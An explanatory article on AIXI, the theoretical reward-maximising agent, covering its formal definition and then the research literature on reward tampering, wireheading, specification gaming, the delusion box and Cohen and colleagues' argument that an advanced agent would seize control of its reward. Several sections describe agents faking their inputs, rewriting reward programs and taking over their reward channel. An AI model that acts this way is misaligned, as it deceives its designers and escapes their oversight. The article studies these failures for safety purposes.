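# AIXI and AI safety: what a perfectly rational reward maximiser would do

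## The agent: AIXI, its prior and its reward

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. It assumes only that some computer program could reproduce the world it faces. It gives every such program a weight, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows the odds. Hutter combined it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which provides a way to assign odds when they are unknown.

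No computer can run AIXI, but AI safety researchers study it because its definition is exact. This lets them reason step by step about what such an agent would do to its supervisors or to the source of its reward, without first guessing how engineers might build it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, still call AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI.

### Actions, percepts and history

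The agent takes turns with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. In cycle $k$ the agent emits an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's only evidence about the environment is the history, the record of all actions and percepts so far. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, and rewards between zero and some maximum.

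Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive 1 when it wins a game and 0 on every other move. If it maximised only the next reward, it would nearly always get 0 whatever it did, so Hutter has the agent maximise the sum of future rewards.

This is the usual setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward by trial and error. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the latest observation, or a short summary of recent ones, contains all the agent needs to know about the present state. Hutter drops that assumption and treats the whole history as the state. No state ever recurs, so the agent cannot simply count what happened the last time it was in the same one. It needs some way to generalise from a single history.

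### A weight for every program

AIXI generalises by treating its environment as a program $q$ that reads actions and prints percepts. It does not know which program it faces, so it considers them all, giving each a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A three-bit program gets 1/8 and a five-bit program 1/32. A program's weight is the chance that coin flips would spell it out if they were fed as input to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

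A preference for short programs is a form of Occam's razor, and it needs a measure of simplicity. The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Changing the Turing machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator added in front, and the translator's length does not depend on the string.

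Solomonoff used these weights for pure prediction, with no actions involved. The probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is the total weight of all programs $p$ whose output on the machine $U$ begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This is Solomonoff induction, which has a strong guarantee on its prediction errors. The error at each step is one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. If some program generates the sequence, the squared errors sum over all steps to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ (about 0.35) times the sequence's complexity. For a sequence whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total cannot exceed 347, so the predictor gives the true next symbol a probability below one half fewer than 1,400 times in an infinite run. A similar bound holds for sequences generated partly by chance, as long as a program can compute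 the probabilities.

$\xi$ is a semimeasure and not, strictly, a probability distribution, because the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Some programs print a few symbols and then compute for ever without printing another, so their weight goes to no next symbol, and no general test can identify these programs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a semimeasure as a function with $\nu(x)\ge\sum_a \nu(xa)$. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. If the next bit has probability 0.6 of being 0 and 0.3 of being 1, the loss is 0.1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between reading this loss as a chance that the sequence ends there and reading it as a mere defect of the predictor.

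### A choice between two programs

Suppose only two programs fit the history, the agent can choose between actions L and R, and it looks just one cycle ahead.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of belief | L pays | R pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward of L is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, and that of R is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The agent therefore takes L, even though R has the larger possible reward.

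Suppose the reward is 0. The first program would have printed 0.5, so this percept rules it out and its weight drops to zero. The second program now has all the weight. Under that program, L is worth 0 and R is worth 1, so the agent's next action is R. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that have become inconsistent with the history.

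In a noisy environment, elimination is gradual. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's share of belief by the probability it gave to the new percept, then rescales the shares to sum to one. If the first environment gives its reward of 0.5 only nine times in ten, and 0 otherwise, then a reward of 0 after L has probability 0.1 under the first environment and 1 under the second. Multiplying these by the earlier shares of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.08 and 0.20, which rescale to about 0.29 and 0.71. The agent still switches to R, which now has an expected reward of 0.71 against 0.13 for L, but it has not ruled out the first environment.

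### The AIXI equation

The full agent does this with every program at once and over many cycles. In his 2012 survey Hutter writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is the universal Turing machine and $q$ ranges over programs. The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ are the real history, so the condition excludes programs that contradict it. The percepts from $k$ onwards are one possible future, so the last sum is the weight of that future. The square bracket contains the total reward in that future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle of the agent's life,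 $m$. Each remaining $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at that point, and each $\max$ picks the best action there. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action instead of its value.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. Its plan is a tree of responses to possible percepts, since a fixed list of actions would ignore what the agent observes. The formula omits the division that would turn weights into probabilities, because dividing would scale every action's score by the same factor and leave the best action unchanged.

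If the agent already knew the true environment, called $\mu$, it would have nothing to learn. Replacing the last sum with $\mu$'s probabilities gives AIμ (AI-mu), the fully informed agent that theorists compare the others against. AIξ (AI-xi) does not know $\mu$ and plans with a mixture, a weighted average over some class of candidate environments. AIXI is the AIξ whose class contains every computable environment and whose weights are the universal prior. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with working demonstrations of small agents of this family, uses the names this way. Hutter's early papers use AIξ and AIXI for the same agent.

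### How far ahead the agent looks

The equation still needs a value for $m$, and Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. The choice considerably affects the agent's behaviour, including how much it explores. If L in the example above gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, it is safe but teaches the agent nothing, while R reveals which program is running. With one cycle left, L is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.2 for R. With $n$ cycles left, always choosing L gives a total of $0.5n$. Trying R first gives 0.2 on average in that cycle, but the agent then knows which action is better and averages 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 in each later cycle. Trying R first therefore gives a higher expected total when $n$ is greater than 4. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, and it does so only when the expected gain in later reward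 exceeds the immediate reward it gives up.

If an agent has no fixed lifetime, its sum of rewards may be infinite. The common remedy is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward $i$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^i$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten cycles ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles ahead. Theorists often describe such an agent as having an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here is 20 cycles. This is a rule of thumb, since the first 20 cycles carry only 64 per cent of the total weight and it takes 59 to reach 95 per cent.

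Any fixed $\gamma$ sets a time scale, and some task will always need a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter consider a discount of $1/i^2$ instead, which makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. The rest of the theory does not determine which discount is right.

### What "optimal" means here

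By construction, AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under its own prior. This does not guarantee that it will do well in the environment it actually inhabits, and no agent can do well in every environment. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with reward 1 for ever, or to "hell", with reward 0 for ever. The environments differ only in which action leads where. An agent that does not know which one it is in cannot do well in both, however intelligent it is.

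Acting is also harder than predicting. Another of Hutter's examples is an environment that rewards only one of $N$ actions. Any agent may have to try the $N-1$ wrong actions first, which means about a million failures if the correct action takes 20 bits to specify. A predictor facing an equally complex sequence would make on the order of 20 errors, because it sees the right answer after every guess, while the agent learns only that the action it chose was wrong. So AIXI has no guarantee as tight as the one for Solomonoff induction.

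Hutter proves two weaker results. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Also, if a single policy can approach the informed agent's average reward throughout a class of environments, the mixture agent for that class does too. Aslanides adds that AIXI learns to correctly predict the value of the policy it is following, though this result does not cover actions it leaves untried. In some environments, AIXI expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, so it stays with an inferior policy permanently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "theoretical gold standard" for a single learning agent, but warns that a badly chosen universal prior can keep it from ever acting well.

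### Why no computer can run it

Finding the shortest program for a string would require running all the shorter candidates, and some of them never stop. No general procedure can tell a program that never stops from one that is merely slow, so Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. One can only approximate it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. The planning is also impractical, because with two actions and two percepts per cycle, a tree 20 cycles deep has about a trillion branches.

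Some incomputable quantities are still limit computable, meaning that some procedure keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proposes limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent. Hutter's 2012 survey said that AIXI was limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that it is not. Choosing the best action exactly may require a comparison between two values that no finite amount of computation can settle. A version of AIXI that accepts any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable. A companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), constructs a different limit-computable agent that explores more, and its average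 shortfall from the best attainable value shrinks to zero.

Hutter's approximation AIXI*tl* outperforms every agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most time $t$ per cycle, but its own computing time is on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. At $l = 100$ that is about $10^{30}$ times $t$. A practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the class of all programs with a mixture of simple statistical models of recent history, and the full tree with random sampling of its branches. Hutter reports that a single such agent learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. These tasks are modest, and they test the approximation far more than they test AIXI itself.

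### A scale of intelligence

AIXI also sets the top of a scale. Legg and Hutter reviewed dozens of informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which removes the need for discounting. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy expects to collect in environment $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. The measure favours agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table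 of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher. AIXI has the maximum score because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the quantity that AIXI maximises.

$\Upsilon$, like $K$, cannot be computed exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This objection seems fair, though limited. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because no uniform distribution over infinitely many environments exists, but this does not show that the simple ones deserve the most weight.

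Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use this scale in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind and several universities whose authors include Legg and Hutter. They take AIXI as the theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence and place human-level and superhuman AI below it. By this they mean that no agent has a higher average reward under the universal prior, not that AIXI collects the most reward in every environment. They add that, because AIXI is a learning procedure, a trained model is fairly compared with AIXI only after AIXI has had the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a narrow set of tests. They also accept that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in the actual world, and that AIXI, being incomputable, lies outside its own class of environments and so cannot model itself as part of the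 world.

### Where the reward comes from

*Universal Intelligence* explicitly makes the reward signal part of the perception that the environment generates. Hutter had the reward come from outside the agent because he expected that people would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate what counts as good. The designer therefore builds in only the goal of collecting reward, and any more specific goals depend on what makes rewards occur in the environment.

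The agent does not start out knowing how its rewards are produced. Each program in its mixture prints rewards along with observations, so each contains a hypothesis about how rewards come about. The agent weighs these hypotheses by program length and fit with the history, as it does hypotheses about anything else. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward combines the state of its battery and body with marks from a teacher. This agent's environment includes the teacher, the battery sensor, the device on which the teacher enters the marks, the cable that carries them and the code that adds them up. AIXI has to learn how all of these work from its percepts.

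## The ways a reward signal can come apart from what it was meant to reward

A cleaning robot, for example, works in an office under a ceiling camera. A program counts the patches of dirt in each camera image, converts the count into a reward between 0 and 1, and sends that number to the robot along a cable. The designers want a clean office, but the robot receives only the number. Four faults can make the number high while the office stays dirty.

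| Fault | What the robot does | What happens to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written rule | Throws a rug over the dirt | The program runs as written on a true image and counts hidden dirt as no dirt |
| Altered program | Edits the code so that it always returns 1 | The program ignores the image |
| Altered inputs | Tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens | The program runs as written on a false image |
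| Altered signal | Overwrites the number on its way in | The program computes a low reward, which never arrives |

Reward tampering means that the robot raises its reward by altering the program that computes it, the program's inputs or the signal that delivers it. If the rule is badly written, the robot can exploit it without tampering, even when the machinery works exactly as its designers built it.

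### A badly written rule

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a miniature version of this robot. It moves around a grid of 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. It receives reward for every cell that does not look dirty to its sensor, while the designer cares only about dirt that reaches the bin. Osei trained a small neural network on the sensor's reward alone. The final policy scored 23 out of a possible 24, covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

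That score is less impressive than it sounds, since a robot that never moved would have scored 20. Osei's comparison of two hand-written policies is more informative. Over 20 random layouts, a policy that always covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor without delivering any, while a policy that always delivers dirt averaged 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 patches. The sensor's reward therefore doesn't favour delivering dirt, which takes more steps.

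Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt in hand, and mixed recordings of proper cleaning into the training. The new policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Any patch the robot deals with in this grid must end up covered, carried or delivered, so the penalised acts account exactly for the difference between the sensor's reward and the true one. Osei had designed the loopholes and so could list them all, but the designers of an office robot have no such list.

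Other designers have created loopholes by accident. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it flipped the brick over instead. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) cites an agent in the video game Road Runner that let itself be killed at the end of the first level and so avoided the harder second level. AIXI is the extreme case of a better learning algorithm, and *Specification gaming* also says that better algorithms can make a slight error in the reward rule matter more, because they may find intricate exploits that weaker ones would miss.

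### Tampering with the program, its inputs or the signal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates an altered reward program with another small grid. The designers want the agent to push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. Two tiles hold the reward program's settings, one for the value of a diamond and one for the value of a rock, and the agent flips a setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The settings are wrong at first and reward rocks, but a human user corrects them if the agent walks past. An agent that maximises the reward it receives does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

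In a second version of the grid, the agent can alter its inputs. The program now scores only what appears in the agent's view of four nearby tiles, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

Input tampering has no sharp boundary. A robot that points its camera at a clean corner has changed what the program sees without damaging anything. Krakovna and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which an agent learning to grasp an object held its hand between the object and the camera, so the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the designers' intentions. An agent tampers if it changes the relation between the world and the program's input more than the designers meant to allow. Designers normally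 mean to allow turning the camera, but not taping a picture over the lens.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate an altered signal with an imagined program that maintains a company's computers. While monitoring memory, the program detects a variable that perfectly tracks its reward and discovers that it can raise the reward by changing that variable. They point out that overwriting the signal affects the reward only at that moment, while a change to the program can last.

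An agent can increase its reward only by changing things the reward depends on. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) map what the reward depends on for agents based on AIXI. If the reward arrives separately from the observation, the agent gains nothing by altering the observation alone. If a program computes the reward from the observation, as with the office camera, the agent has a reason to alter it. The agent may also have a reason not to, since a robot that navigates by the same camera blinds itself when it covers the lens. Everitt and colleagues note that this second reason disappears when the agent and the reward program have separate sensors.

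Designers need to know which fault they face, because fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a secure cable will still deliver a full reward for hidden dirt. AIXI, however, does not distinguish between the four faults, because its environment programs do not label any part of the environment as the reward program. Everitt and colleagues observe that no standard mathematical model of an environment includes such a label, so somebody has to add that interpretation.

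### Wireheading, reward hacking and specification gaming

Researchers have not settled on terms for these faults. "Wireheading" comes from experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed a button to stimulate these centres, even when it meant going without food and sleep. Everitt and Hutter use the word for altering the reward signal or the program behind it. Majha and colleagues use it more broadly, for any corruption of the agent's own parts that maximises reward, including its sensors and its stored beliefs.

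Researchers agree that "specification gaming" includes exploiting a badly written rule, but disagree about whether it includes reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they count tampering as one form of it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) also counts tampering as specification gaming, and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering to exclude merely gaming a rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction, comparing gaming to a company exploiting a loophole in the law and tampering to a company influencing how the law is made.

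"Reward hacking" is the loosest of the three terms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a synonym for specification gaming. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) at first does the same, but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering and wireheading. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for exploits it carries out once in use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and divides the failures into those where a system games its training signal and those where it breaks a constraint that its developers thought secure.

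Majha and colleagues conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is either wireheading or specification gaming. This is plausible for an agent like AIXI, which pursues reward by definition, but less plausible for trained systems, which may pursue something other than the reward they were trained on.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied altered inputs and altered signals with one imaginary device. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent's senses. Each action combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box to run. The box applies this program to every percept from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. Its initial program changes nothing.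 A cleaning robot could leave that program in place, or load one that turns every percept into an image of a spotless floor and a reward of 1.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents built on the AIXI pattern. The agents learn and plan in the same way, and differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future. None knows about the box at first, but Ring and Orseau assume that each has explored enough to think it likely that one exists. They argue informally for most of their results, which they call "statements" rather than theorems.

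The reward-seeking agent, which includes AIXI, loads a program that sets its reward to 1 for ever. Let $P$ be the probability that it gives to the existence of a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone brings at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

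$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work yields a reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but only the maximum reward can prevent it in an agent that is certain of the box.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. It succeeds once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that meets the condition. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough to make trying to fake success worth as much as achieving it. Replacing the reward with a goal therefore does not remove the problem when the goal refers only to what the agent observes. Goals that refer to the world itself, which some proposed remedies use, need a separate analysis.

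The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated enough that it makes errors, so it has the box produce a sequence it can predict perfectly. Like the goal seeker, it has to stop observing the real world to do this, whereas the reward seeker can change its reward and still observe the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so its score rises as the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history falls. The agent already knows which program it has loaded, so it learns nothing about the world behind the box from the box's output. Suppose all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/16 and the true environment has a weight of 1/1,024. If the agent sees only the box's invented percepts, it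 can at best rule out every environment without a box, which leaves a weight of 1/16. To get closer to 1/1,024, it must let real observations through. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment. They only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for a general AI, which seems too generous. The agent has no use for false percepts because it values only information, but for the same reason a cleaning robot of this kind would study dirt and have no incentive to remove it. Knowledge seekers can also fail to gather information. When Aslanides ran small versions of several such agents, two that sought out unpredictable percepts became "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring in favour of a source of random percepts. A third, which valued a percept only for how much it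 changed the agent's beliefs, explored normally.

### A demonstration in a small maze

The same thesis includes a visual demonstration of wireheading in AIXIjs, a program that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a blue tile that, once visited, replaces the reward in every later percept with the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the blue tile. After that, every action earns the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

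Majha and colleagues added three more blue tiles to the program. One changes the reward function so that every location gives the maximum reward, another replaces the agent's observations so that it seems to be surrounded by gold, and a third changes the function that produces those observations. Some agents failed to use the tiles because their computing power was limited, but they used them consistently when given a long enough planning horizon.

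These demonstrations illustrate the theory but are weak evidence about anything else. The programmers put the blue tile in the maze and made its payoff enormous. The agent also heads for the tile before visiting it, so its model must already include what the tile does. A real robot would first have to discover that its reward passes through a cable and learn what would happen if it interfered with that cable.

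### When the observed reward is the only evidence

One might hope that a sufficiently intelligent agent, if it cared about what its designers wanted, would work out which of its rewards were genuine. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, investigate when this is possible. In their model each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which reflects what the designers want. The agent never sees it. It sees an observed reward

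$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In most states it might leave the reward unchanged. In a state where the robot's sensor has short-circuited, it might turn every true reward into 1. The model does not specify where the fault lies, so it covers bad rules and tampering alike.

Suppose the cleaning robot has only two states, cleaning the floor and covering the lens, and observes a reward of 1 in both. Two worlds, among others, would produce these observations.

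| | Cleaning the floor | Covering the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 1 |
| True reward in world A | 1 | 0 |
| True reward in world B | 0 | 1 |

People find world B absurd because they know what cleaning is for. The robot can judge only by its rewards, which are identical in the two worlds however often it visits each state. If its prior odds were 4 to 1 in favour of world A, Bayes' rule leaves them at 4 to 1 after a million steps, because each percept was equally likely in both worlds. A preference for shorter programs might favour one world, but that preference would come from the prior rather than the evidence.

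Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. A robot that spends a share $f$ of its $t$ steps cleaning has regret $(1-f)t$ in world A and $ft$ in world B. Whatever $f$ is, the larger of these is at least $t/2$, which is half the regret of the worst possible policy.

Their no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any number of states. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$

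$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{the largest worst-case regret of any policy}$$

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward $\dot R(s)$ instead has true reward $1-\dot R(s)$. The corruption function also differs, so that the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. The agent therefore cannot tell the two worlds apart and behaves identically in both, so it misses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other.

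Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add assumptions that should help the agent: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. They construct a set of worlds that meets these assumptions and test two agents on it. One maximises observed reward, while the other uses observed reward as evidence to estimate true reward and maximises that estimate. With ten states that might be corrupt, either agent can end up with a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could have received 1. Each explores, settles on the state that looks best, and cannot discover that this state is corrupt.

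More data of the same kind would not help the robot. It might help if the robot could also learn the value of covering the lens from states where the lens is uncovered. It could then compare the reports, and most of them would be right if few enough states were corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also examine quantilisation, which limits the damage by having the agent choose partly at random instead of always taking the option that looks best.

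AIXI maximises observed reward. True reward is not in its equation, so it has no reason to distinguish world A from world B. When both states give an observed reward of 1, AIXI is indifferent between cleaning the floor and covering the lens. If cleaning gave slightly less, it would cover the lens.

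## The argument that the agent would seize control of its reward

A robot has a reason to cover its lens only if it predicts that doing so will raise its reward. In the demonstrations with blue tiles, the agents' models of the maze already contained that prediction. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would discover by experiment that such tampering raises its reward, and would then take control of whatever delivers that reward. The argument has six assumptions, which Cohen, the lead author, defends one by one in a post on the forum LessWrong, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). By "sufficiently advanced" he means capable of taking over the world if it had a reason to, and he makes no such claim about human-level AI.

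The conclusion predates the argument by Cohen and colleagues. Daniel Dewey wrote in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward. Since this goal does not match human goals, he expected such agents often to work against people. Ring and Orseau's analysis of the delusion box, published the same year, assumed an agent that already thought such a box was likely to exist. Cohen and colleagues instead start with an agent that has never tampered with anything and ask why it would begin.

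### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Their thought experiment assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the result becomes the agent's reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number. Cohen explains the set-up at length in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

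Two hypotheses explain the rewards. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera records. "Distal" and "proximal" mean far from and near to the agent's own computation. Cohen takes the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which asks why, for example, a perception is about a distant tree and not about the light that reaches the eye.

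| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A sheet of paper reading 0.3 hides the box | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On ordinary steps the predictions agree, so the evidence favours neither, however many such steps the agent takes.

The sheet of paper lets the agent tell the two hypotheses apart. The reward reaches the agent through the camera, so the agent receives 0.3. This is inconsistent with the distal hypothesis, whose weight drops to zero. The result could not have been different, because every reward the agent sees comes through the physical channel. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to separate a message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending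 the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

A patched distal hypothesis, that the reward matches the box unless something blocks the view, could survive the test. This doesn't help the designers, because the patched hypothesis also predicts a reward of 1 when a sheet of paper reading 1 blocks the view. An agent that believes this hypothesis therefore has the same reason to put the paper there.

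The camera is only one step in delivering the reward. Under other proximal hypotheses, the reward equals the number sent down the cable or the number stored in a certain memory cell. Similar experiments would distinguish between these, and each would favour the step closer to the agent. The argument also works without a magic box. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and it tests the proximal hypothesis by gluing a photograph of a smile over the lens.

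The problem arises even though the magic box measures the right quantity perfectly. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which he thinks suggests that designers could avoid the problem by choosing the reward more carefully. Any reward has to reach the agent by some physical route, which the agent can interfere with.

Cohen also disagrees with Everitt and colleagues about the fault described earlier in which the agent alters the program that computes its reward. He calls this a phantom problem for an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. If the designers build a known reward program into the agent, the agent does not need to model that program and so never considers changing it, though it can still fake the program's inputs. AIXI has no built-in reward program, so the argument that it would seize control of its reward applies to the camera, the program and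 the cable.

### Whether the agent would ask where reward comes from

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. To outperform a human therapist, it would probably need to be at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. The environment includes whatever produces the reward, so an agent this capable would think of the proximal hypothesis, as people already have. AIXI satisfies the assumption by definition, since its mixture contains every computable environment.

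Critics replied that an agent might collect a great deal of reward without thinking about reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner had argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming the system's goal. Cohen accepts that this can happen in a narrow task such as chess, where an agent that only tries to win will also collect the reward for winning. He then describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few plays of each game to find out what produces reward and the remaining plays to obtain it. He argues that an agent that has learned this method would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

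The critics answered that an agent can understand where reward comes from and still not pursue it. One imagined a monk who correctly predicts that a drug would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he wants. Another pointed out that many players want a high score, but not by cheating. Cohen replied that the deeper motive makes no difference, because an agent that treats reward as evidence of success and then pursues success is deliberately optimising reward. He also conceded that the wording of his first assumption did not make clear that it includes modelling the source of reward.

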